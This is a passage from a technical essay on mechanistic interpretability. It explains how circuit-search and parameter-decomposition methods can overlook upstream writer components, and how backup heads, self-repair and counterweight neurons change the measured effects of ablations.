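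Scoring every component once in the intact model removes the dependence on order, so A scores 4 wherever it is in the list. But each reader still scores 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the circuit again contains A without any component to carry its signal to the output. Anyone using these scores has to add the missing readers afterwards.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a finished circuit. Let $F(X)$ be the average margin after ablating everything outside a set of components $X$, with $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit.

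- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit on its own does about as well as the model.
- Completeness: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so removing the same parts from both has about the same result.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other circuit components for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

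Minimality requires each component to have a large conditional effect for at least one ablated set $K$. The effect depends heavily on $K$, so a low score for one choice of $K$ doesn't justify discarding a component. A backup name mover may pass only if $K$ contains the main name movers. An inhibition head would score low with that same $K$, because its most important readers would be ablated, but it could pass with $K$ empty or with $K$ containing the other inhibition heads. In a circuit of 26 heads, each head has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets $K$, too many to test them all.

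The criteria can show that something is missing without showing what. If we add sixteen components to the ten-reader example, each contributing 1 to the margin directly, the total becomes 20. The backward search keeps these sixteen and drops A, although A is worth four times as much as any of them. The circuit preserves 16/20, or 80%, of the margin, not far below the 87% that Wang and colleagues' own circuit preserved. The completeness test shows the same shortfall of 4 for every choice of $K$. Omitting ten unrelated components worth 0.4 each would produce the same shortfall, so the scores do not distinguish one important missing writer from several minor missing components. Minimality cannot help, because it applies only to components inside the circuit.

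High faithfulness can also be misleading. The ACDC experiments tested ACDC and two older pruning methods, adapted to circuit search, on a network whose weights had been scrambled so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences. With zero ablation, both older methods still found subsets of the scrambled network that partly imitated the original model's behaviour. A search that optimises a circuit's score can therefore assemble a mechanism that the network does not use.

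### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain incomplete circuits by how a reader combines its inputs. If reader B needs both A1 and A2, the three form an AND gate. If either input is enough, they form an OR gate. If the two contributions add up, they form an ADDER gate. Which connections a search recovers depends on whether it uses noising (corrupted values in a normal run) or denoising (normal values in a corrupted run).

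| Gate | Noising recovers | Denoising recovers |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both connections | At most one |
| OR | At most one | Both connections |
| ADDER | Both connections | Both connections |

When either of two components, A1 or A2, is enough to produce the output (an OR gate), a circuit search that uses noising recovers at most one of their connections. Whether it recovers one or neither depends on the method. If ACDC corrupts A1 first, the output doesn't change because A2 still works, so ACDC removes A1's connection. It then corrupts A2 as well, which changes the output, so it keeps A2's connection. Starting with A2 would have kept A1's connection instead. Methods that estimate every connection's effect from gradients recover neither, because each connection has almost no effect while the other works. Methods that learn a mask over all connections at once usually recover one, and the mask's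 starting values determine which.

The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. To test completeness, Chen and colleagues remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far performance falls, rather than testing every subset $K$. By this definition, the smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate, because breaking one input disables an AND gate. The smallest circuit that meets one criterion can therefore fail the other.

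To fix this, they run both interventions and combine the results. A connection that only noising recovers belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising recovers belongs to an OR gate, and one that both recover belongs to an ADDER. They tested this in GPT-2 small on three tasks with a gradient method, a learned mask and ACDC. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. Both kinds of circuit were about equally faithful.

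The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For ACDC circuits with 5,000 connections on the indirect object task, two runs differed by 127 fewer connections on average with the combined method. In the circuits that ACDC found for this task, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

The sorting into gates is only approximate. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections will appear only in the larger circuit and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the two circuits equal numbers of connections, but the cut-offs may still fall at different effect sizes.

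The result has a more serious limit for hidden writers, because the analysis assumes that the reader connects directly to the output. In the ten-reader example, B1 to B10 form an ADDER gate at the output, which both interventions should recover in full. They do so only if each connection's effect exceeds the threshold, and each effect is 0.4, which is below it. Denoising starts with every connection corrupted and restores them one at a time. Restoring a reader's connection to the output raises the margin by only 0.4, so the search treats the connection as unimportant and fixes it at its normal value. Once all ten are fixed, restoring A's signal to a reader changes nothing downstream. Both searches therefore discard A, and combining them does not recover it.

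### Evaluating connections or whole components

The score of a finished circuit also depends on what the evaluation ablates. Suppose a search keeps A and all ten readers, because each reader has some other important input, but keeps only one of A's ten connections. An evaluation that ablates whole components ablates only those outside the circuit. A is inside, so its signal still reaches all ten readers and contributes 4, and the evaluation misses the effect of removing the other nine connections. An evaluation that ablates connections ablates those nine, so A contributes only 0.4.

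*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this kind of gap in trained models, where circuits scored far lower when the evaluation zeroed connections instead of source components. Zeroing thousands of connections can push a model into states that no prompt would produce, so the lower score does not prove that every missing connection matters. The higher score is weak evidence that the listed connections are enough, because zeroing source components leaves many unlisted connections working. Testing a claim that a writer acts through particular readers requires an evaluation at the level of connections.

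### Removing the circuit and searching again

Researchers can look for missed components by removing the circuit and searching what is left. A 2026 study of animacy, the distinction between living and lifeless things, did this and found no strong backup. That result does not by itself show that the first search found everything important.

That conclusion does not follow for writers that feed the circuit. In the model with ten writers and one reader, a backward search keeps B, which is worth 4, and drops the ten writers, which are worth 0.4 each. If we remove B and search again, every writer's measured effect is zero because nothing reads its output. The second search correctly finds no backup, but the first circuit is still missing all the components that supply B's input. The second search can't reveal this omission, since it would return the same result if those writers had never existed.

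If a second search finds nothing after the circuit is removed, that is reasonable evidence that the model has no single strong alternative to the circuit, at least under the ablation the researchers used. A component that could produce the behaviour without the circuit would keep its effect after the removal, or even gain one, so a strong one should exceed the threshold.

An empty second search is weaker evidence against an alternative made of many small parts. In the model with a total margin of 20, removing the sixteen components in the circuit leaves A and its ten readers, which still produce a margin of 4. A second backward search with the same threshold removes the readers and then A, as the first one did, and finds nothing. The remaining margin is more informative than the empty search. If performance stays well above chance without the circuit, a search that finds nothing has missed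 something. No working alternative is left if performance falls to chance.

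## When a single parameter counts as necessary

Parameter decomposition works with much smaller parts than heads or connections. It splits a model's weight matrices into thousands of pieces and determines which pieces are necessary at each token. Most pieces count as unnecessary on any given token, so the result for each piece depends heavily on whether the method tests it with the other unnecessary pieces switched off, on, or both.

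### Splitting a weight matrix

The method writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^{\top}.$$

Here $V_c$ is the direction that subcomponent $c$ reads and $U_c$ is the direction it writes. The singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues applied to attention heads is also a sum of this kind, but its directions are mutually perpendicular, and it never has more pieces than the rank of the matrix. Parameter decomposition learns its pieces by gradient descent, based on how removing them affects the final output. It can use more pieces than the rank, which lets it separate mechanisms that share dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 3,584 subcomponents for matrices of rank at most 768.

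The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used larger components that could span the whole network. On each input it estimated every component's contribution from gradients, kept the $k$ components with the highest scores, and trained those to reproduce the original output by themselves. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out that each component took as much memory as the original network, that the user had to choose $k$ in advance, and that gradient scores are often poor estimates of causal importance. Their method instead uses rank-one subcomponents and defines importance by ablation.

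### Causal importance

On their definition, a subcomponent is causally unimportant on an input if one can ablate it by any amount without changing the model's output. A number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the subcomponent resists ablation. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \in [0,1].$$

If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1, so the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if $g_c = 0.4$, any value from 0.4 to 1. The importances are correct if the masked model gives approximately the original output for every choice of $r_c$. Each subcomponent has its own $r_c$, so the condition covers every combination of full and partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents.

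Measuring $g_c$ directly would take too many runs, so a second neural network predicts it from the model's activations. Training adjusts this network and the subcomponents together. A reconstruction loss penalises changes that the masks cause in the model's output, while a sparsity penalty, the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all subcomponents, pushes the importances towards zero. Without the sparsity penalty, the second network could satisfy the condition by predicting $g_c = 1$ for every subcomponent.

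### How the sparsity penalty can discard a writer

One can work out from these definitions alone, without an experiment, when the penalty will discard a writer that matters in the intact model. Suppose that A writes 3 to the stream, B adds twice that value to the logit, a third part D subtracts 6 from the logit whatever A does, and the rest of the model adds 1. With masks on the three parts, the logit is

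$$1 + 6\,m_A m_B - 6\,m_D.$$

| $m_A$ | $m_B$ | $m_D$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (intact model) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Suppose first that unimportant parts are always fully off, so that each mask equals $g_c$ (we will call these plain masks). Removing B and D together leaves the logit at 1, so the method can set both importances to zero. With $m_B = 0$, the logit no longer depends on $m_A$. Keeping A now adds to the sparsity penalty without improving anything, so training reduces $g_A$ to zero as well. The method labels all three parts unimportant, although removing any one of them from the intact model changes the logit by 6.

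Bushnaq and colleagues describe pairs like B and D, whose parts may be removable together but not singly, for example because they push the output in opposite directions. The stricter condition counts both parts as important. In this example it also counts A as important. If $g_B = 0$, the mask on B may be 1 as well as 0, so A is unimportant only if it can be removed while B, which reads it, is switched on. It can't be, because the masks 0, 1, 1 give −5. The logit stays at 1 under every permitted mask only if all three importances are 1.

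One permitted choice of masks ablates A and leaves every other mask at 1, which is the ordinary ablation of A in the intact model. So if the condition holds exactly, any subcomponent with $g = 0$ has no effect in the intact model, and no conditional effect when any set of other unimportant subcomponents is ablated.

When two parts are redundant, the condition does not determine which one counts as important. Either can have importance 1 while the other has 0, as with the OR gates in circuit search.

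Plain masks also permit a decomposition unrelated to how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a separate component for every training input, with weights chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input. Reconstruction is perfect if all the other components are off, but the components are just a lookup table, made without examining how the model computes its outputs. Allowing the other components to be on rules this out, because they would interfere with the one meant to produce the output.

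### Random and adversarial masks

No one can check every combination of masks, so stochastic parameter decomposition draws each $r_c$ at random from a uniform distribution. In the example with A, B and D, wrongly setting all three importances to zero gives an average squared error of 7 in the logit, so training would penalize the mistake. The worst masks give a squared error of 36.

The gap between typical and worst masks can be much larger with many small subcomponents. Suppose 100 subcomponents each add 0.1 to a logit and another 100 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 200 leaves the logit unchanged. Random masks usually change it by about 0.4, because the errors largely cancel. Switching off only the 100 negative ones raises it by 10.

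For this reason, the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a second reconstruction loss. The method uses gradient ascent to search for values of $r_c$ that make the output as wrong as possible, then trains the decomposition to keep the output accurate under those values. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this loss, the search could find masks that made the output worse than random.

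The training procedure also tests writers with their readers fully intact. For each token, it picks a random number from 1 to 24, masks that many of the model's 24 decomposed matrices and leaves the others unchanged. When it masks a writer's matrix, it leaves any given other matrix unchanged a third of the time. If that other matrix contains the writer's reader, wrongly removing the writer causes an error that training can correct. The 2025 version had a similar safeguard, an extra loss that masked one matrix at a time.

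Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, found another use for masking only some of the matrices. They decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. With so little data, most subcomponents go unused, and training can add computation to them that the original model never performed. Keeping some original matrices in place makes this harder, because the added computation cannot rely on the other subcomponents being there.

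They also trained with plain masks, because random masks give a noisier signal. Bushnaq and colleagues omit the plain-mask loss. They report that training with it can give almost perfect reconstruction under plain masks without capturing any more of what the model computes.

An adversarial search can also be too strict. A network with more circuits than neurons may have many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little interference. The 200 small subcomponents above could be such circuits. A search that keeps the positive contributions and deletes the negative ones would make them all look important, although the model barely uses any of them. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same value of $r_c$ for a subcomponent on every sequence in a batch. The search can then still exploit systematic faults, but it can exploit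 little of the noise on any one input.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, a token position needs 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%. They did not decompose the final output matrix. It stays fully on in every test, so anything a subcomponent writes directly to the logits remains visible.

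The rest are unimportant only approximately. The researchers measured the model's loss on held-out text while changing what happened to the subcomponents with zero importance:

| Unimportant subcomponents | Loss, nats |
|---|---|
| Original model, not decomposed | 2.71 |
| All fully on | 2.72 |
| Partly on, at random | 2.84 |
| All fully off | 2.94 |

The loss is 0.22 higher with all of them off than with all of them on, so the typical probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower. Each one may have little effect at a given position, but together they have a clear effect.

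The decomposition is also far from meeting the condition for every mask. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's is 0.83 nats after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential to the model's output, and the search found them even though it had to use the same settings across 128 sequences.

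The guarantee for hidden writers therefore carries over only partly to the trained decomposition. Low importance is good evidence that a subcomponent can be absent under typical masks and under a short adversarial search, but weaker evidence that it can be absent when one reader is on and that reader's usual competitors are off. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it for the ablations someone might realistically perform, on the inputs that person cares about.

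The list of subcomponents also varies between training runs. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. A claim that the model needs a certain subcomponent therefore applies to one decomposition as well as to one input.

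### Activation, importance and attribution

A subcomponent's activation, unlike its importance, measures only how strongly it responds to its input:

$$a_c = \|U_c\|\,V_c^{\top}\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the vector entering the matrix.

On real text the two measures often agree. One subcomponent in the third layer's MLP matters mainly on verbs. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 12.7 on "do" and 19.1 on the first "like", and its importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0. Because that activation is not zero, a list of active subcomponents would include this one even though it isn't needed to produce the output.

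To trace how information flows, Bushnaq and colleagues draw a graph whose connections combine both measures. The attribution from an earlier subcomponent $c'$ to a later one $c$ is

$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}.$$

The asterisk means that gradients through all other subcomponents are blocked, so the derivative measures only the direct connection. The factor $g_{c'}$ makes every outgoing attribution zero when the importance is zero. If a faulty test assigns a writer zero importance, the writer disappears from the graph, however strongly it responds and however sensitive its readers are.

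### Six subcomponents or 150

The choice of masks made a large difference when the researchers looked for the subcomponents behind one prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set of importances that would preserve this prediction. With random and adversarial masks during the search, the set contained 150 subcomponents, counted separately at each position. With plain masks it contained six. They then tested both sets under all three kinds of mask:

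| Masks during the test | Probability of "her", 150 subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six form two pathways that make sense. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the next position through attention in the last layer, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. The four also matter in the intact model, where ablating the last of them alone changes the top prediction to "his". The same six predict "her" after "The lady lost" with probability 0.895 under plain masks, but only 0.275 under random ones.

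Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six raise the probability of "her" but do not suppress pathways that favour other words. Plain masks switch those pathways off, so few other words get much probability. Adversarial masks switch some of them back on, and other words become more likely than "her". The researchers see another warning sign in the fact that sets found with plain masks often do better than the model itself. That sign does not distinguish the two sets here, because the larger one reaches 1.000 under plain masks.

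The difference between 150 and 6 also doesn't directly measure the effect of the masks, because the adversarial search used a sparsity penalty weight of 0.09 and the plain search used 1.0. A heavier penalty leaves fewer subcomponents whatever the masks. The collapse under adversarial masks is stronger evidence that the six are incomplete. A search with random masks alone found 14 subcomponents, and these collapsed in the same way.

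The experiment does not isolate hidden writers. The additional subcomponents may include writers whose readers are missing from the small set, but also parts that suppress rival words or keep activations at a normal size. Telling them apart would require switching one reader back on at a time and checking whether its writer regained an effect. The larger set may also be missing writers, because the search could only choose among subcomponents to which the original decomposition had given some importance on this prompt, and so could not recover any that training had wrongly discarded.

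### An effect that plain masks conceal

On a second prompt, the effect of an ablation comes closer to vanishing. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with probability 0.547, and the adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents. Five of these write the output of the second layer's attention at the last position. Ablating these five in the intact model lowers the probability to 0.015. Ablating them from the set of 158 lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but under plain masks, which turn all the unimportant parts off, it stays at about 1.000.

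Plain masks may remove so much of the competition that ">" wins easily without the writers' contribution. This is more likely to be the main reason than missing readers, because the set still includes query subcomponents in the next layer that receive strong input from these writers. A writer's measured effect can therefore shrink to zero while its readers are still in place.

The fourth layer's attention shows that a part can be necessary without carrying relevant information. Ablating all but one of its output subcomponents in the set lowers the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Ablating the last one too essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this last subcomponent sets the typical size of activations for many later parts, as a constant bias would, and plays no sophisticated role in closing brackets.

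Plain masks have produced misleading circuits with another method too. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes tests on two-layer transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. The pruning method learns which nodes to keep for a task and sets the rest to zero. It found about 10 nodes that could choose "he" or "she" to match a name. It also found about 30 that could solve a nonsense version of the task, which required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The original model had no reason to learn this nonsense task, yet the pruned model was right more than 95% of the time.

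One of the pronoun circuits also shows how such pruning can hide upstream components. In the original model, an attention head attends strongly to the earlier name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token, and it works only because its remaining value nodes respond to little except names. Any component that helped the original head find the name through its queries or keys has lost that route to the output, so a later test in the pruned circuit would show no effect from it through this head, even if the original attention pattern depended on it.

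Based on their prompts, Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that subnetworks found by most other methods are faithful, because those methods use no adversarial masks. The evidence supports rechecking such subnetworks with some of the discarded parts switched on. It comes from a few prompts in one small model and a few tasks in sparse models, so it doesn't show how often circuits in larger models would fail.

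### Two bracket subcomponents on three scales

The bracket prompt also provides a case where the sign of an interaction depends on how one measures the output. The two subcomponents with the largest direct contributions to ">" are in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers. Ablating one of them lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.158, ablating the other lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. From these four numbers we can calculate the pairwise interaction, the joint effect minus the two single effects:

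| Scale | First effect | Second effect | Sum | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.693 | 0.501 | −0.192 |
| Log-probability | 1.24 | 0.81 | 2.05 | 2.48 | +0.42 |
| Log-odds | 1.86 | 1.32 | 3.19 | 3.22 | +0.03 |

In probability, the joint drop is smaller than the sum of the single drops. It had to be, because the single drops add up to 0.693 and the probability started at only 0.547. In log-probability, the joint drop is larger than the sum. The first ablation multiplies the probability by 0.29 and the second by 0.44. Multiplying by both factors would give a probability of 0.070, but the measured probability is 0.046.

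The log-odds of ">" are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other tokens. On this scale, the two effects are almost exactly additive, as we would expect if each subcomponent added a fixed amount to the logit of ">" and left the other logits alone. But the researchers' attribution graph also shows a strong connection from the third-layer subcomponent to the pathway that drives the fourth-layer one. This serial connection would by itself make the interaction in the logit negative, so either its effect here is small or something else offsets it.

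Conclusions about hiding depend on the scale used. The first subcomponent lowers the probability by 0.389 in the intact model but by only 0.197 once the second is gone, so about half of its effect seems to be hidden. Its effect grows from 1.24 to 1.66 in log-probability and hardly changes in log-odds, from 1.86 to 1.90. A researcher might conclude from probabilities alone that one subcomponent works partly through the other, or from log-probabilities alone that the two back each other up.

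Complete hiding does not depend on the scale. If the output without B is exactly the same whether or not A is present, A's conditional effect is zero in probability, log-probability and log-odds. If A also raises the output in the intact model, it does so on all three scales, and the interaction is negative on each. Only partial hiding, which trained models nearly always show, can look like its opposite when the scale changes.

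## Backups, counterweights and changes in measured effect

Ablating one component can also increase another's measured effect. This typically happens when the two are redundant, and researchers call such compensation self-repair. In contrast, a component's measured effect shrinks when the components that read its output are ablated. When both changes occur in one model, they can cancel.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

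When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the margin for the correct name fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that act directly on the logits and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly copy the repeated name. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, had made the model robust to missing parts.

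In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required for it. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the top token's logit through the final output matrix, with the effect of ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, the effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although ablation also disrupts later layers and so would be expected to have the larger effect. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the top token's logit, and late MLP layers that had been lowering that logit lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

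Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied so much between heads and tokens that they doubted a single explanation would cover it. Some of it comes from the final normalisation, because removing a head's output usually shortens the vector being normalised, which scales up what the other components add to the logits. They roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

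Another source is a mechanism called anti-erasure. Suppose a component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that reads it subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the earlier component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even though there is no backup. A few neurons can account for much of the anti-erasure. On over 40% of the tokens where one head in Llama-7B had its largest direct effects, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the effect.

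With a reader like this, a writer's effect can even change sign, depending on what has already been ablated. Suppose A writes 3, B adds twice that to the logit, a second reader N subtracts 1.4 times that, and the rest of the model adds 1:

| Already ablated | Logit with A | Logit without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| N | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| B | −3.2 | 1 | −4.2 |
| B and N | 1 | 1 | 0 |

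Removing N more than triples A's effect, removing B reverses its sign, and removing both hides the effect, even though A is not a backup for either reader.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turn the search for backups into a score, which they call conditional co-ablation. The user supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the method measures how much ablating $u$ changes the logits in the intact model, $\delta z_u$, and how much it changes them after $S$ has been removed, $\delta z_{u|S}$. The score is the growth in the size of the change:

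$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over inputs. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. The method needs two runs per head and two shared runs, but no gradients or list of correct answers.

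The subtraction distinguishes the dormant backup in their proof from the unconnected component. After $S$ is removed, ablating the backup takes away the whole direction $w$ that it supplies, so it scores $\mathcal{E}(w)$, which is positive, while the unconnected component still scores zero.

A second result shows which interactions enter the score. For any set of components $T$, let $I_T$ be the part of their joint effect that the interactions of its smaller subsets do not explain:

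$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,\delta z_A.$$

For two components this is the pairwise interaction. The joint effect of any set is the sum of $I_T$ over all its non-empty subsets. If we subtract the joint effect of $S$ from that of $S$ and $u$ together, every term without $u$ cancels, which leaves

$$\delta z_{u|S} = \delta z_u + \sum_{s} I_{\{u,s\}} + \sum_{s,s'} I_{\{u,s,s'\}} + \cdots$$

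With three name movers, there are eight terms: the head's own effect, three pairwise interactions, three third-order interactions and one fourth-order interaction. Measuring $u$ before and after the removal gives their exact total without measuring each term. The total can be small even if individual terms are large, because they can cancel.

The score can also be negative. If the ablated set $S$ contains everything that reads the writer $u$, then $\delta z_{u|S} = 0$ and the score is $-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$. This is the lowest score $u$ can get, because $\mathcal{E}$ is never negative, and it is lower the larger $u$'s effect was in the intact model. Gong and colleagues note that a negative score means a shrinking effect, but they are looking for backups and so rank heads by positive growth, which puts hidden writers at the bottom of the list even though the method measures them.

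A high score doesn't always indicate a backup either, because $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change and not whether it helps. In the table above, removing B changes A's effect from 1.8 to −4.2. The effect is larger in magnitude, so A would score as a backup for B, even though A makes the output worse when B is removed.

### How well the score finds the known backups

In Gong and colleagues' experiments, zero-ablating the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

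They then ranked the other 141 heads and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Ranking of heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
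| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, normalisation frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth in effect after removing other heads instead | 0.40 |

The last row controls for the amount of damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, lost margin and how far they moved the logits. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

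The 0.941 is less impressive than it looks, because the labels come from a similar measurement. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct influence on the logits after removing the name movers. The change in direct contribution, which closely follows that criterion, reaches 0.971. A ranking based on which heads are active together reaches 0.93, which does not contradict the proof because the proof covers only scores computed from one component at a time.

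A freezing experiment gives more independent evidence. After removing the name movers, the researchers fixed the outputs of selected heads at their values from the intact run, so these outputs could not change in response to the removal. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth reduced the margin by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups reduced it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, with a wide spread. The changes in these heads' outputs therefore help maintain the margin that remains after the removal.

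The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The score correlated positively with the repair each head carried in eleven of twelve tests across four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit completed it better than adding random heads did, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

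Redundancy also appears in small models trained on algorithmic tasks. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) ablated a class of components in transformers that sort sequences. Removing one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing all of them lowered it by 43.8%. The joint drop is 14 times the average single drop, but only part of that ratio reflects redundancy, because removing several components would be expected to lower accuracy more than removing one even if none were redundant.

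### Counterweights and the dose axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a compensating component responds to an earlier one with a fixed gain that is already present in the intact model, rather than starting to compensate when something breaks. Ablation makes this gain visible by changing its input.

They tested this by asking four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements are true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then corresponds to a dose

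$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when it takes its partner's value. Ordinary ablations also have doses, but the experimenter does not choose them. If a neuron's activation is 2 on a statement and −2 on its partner, setting it to zero is a dose of 0. If the activations are 10 and 8, the midpoint is 9, $\Delta$ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −9, far beyond the partner's value. Doses that vary from prompt to prompt could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

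At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or attention direction $r$ supports the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Between doses of +1 and −1, the result was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is positive, $r$ is a relay. It loses effect as the core's signal weakens, as any component does when the one it reads from is removed. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ is a counterweight. One neuron in Mistral-7B has $\mathrm{own}_r = -0.393$ and $\gamma_r = -0.398$. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at the neutral dose, and has almost no effect once the core is fully swapped. Swapping the core stops the neuron from lowering the margin but doesn't make it raise the margin,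 although someone who compared only the intact and fully swapped models might think it did.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13 directions, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the models in general, because the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

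The weights partly predict the size of the slope. Ahmad and colleagues took the cosine between the direction the core writes and the directions $r$ reads, and compared it with the cosines of 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Across all four models, the rank correlation with $|\gamma_r|$ was 0.73. This is expected if the core acts on $r$ through a direct channel. However, the same cosine predicts $r$'s effect in the intact model about equally well, and does not predict whether $r$ is a relay or a counterweight.

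The evidence that the response is a straight line is also limited. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance at +½ and −½, depending on the model. But straight segments between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at those doses better, and a quadratic curve did better still. The tests therefore support a smooth, roughly linear response, which levels off beyond a dose of −1.

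Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure, because swapping a signal doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm the way deleting it does.

### Recruited or standing

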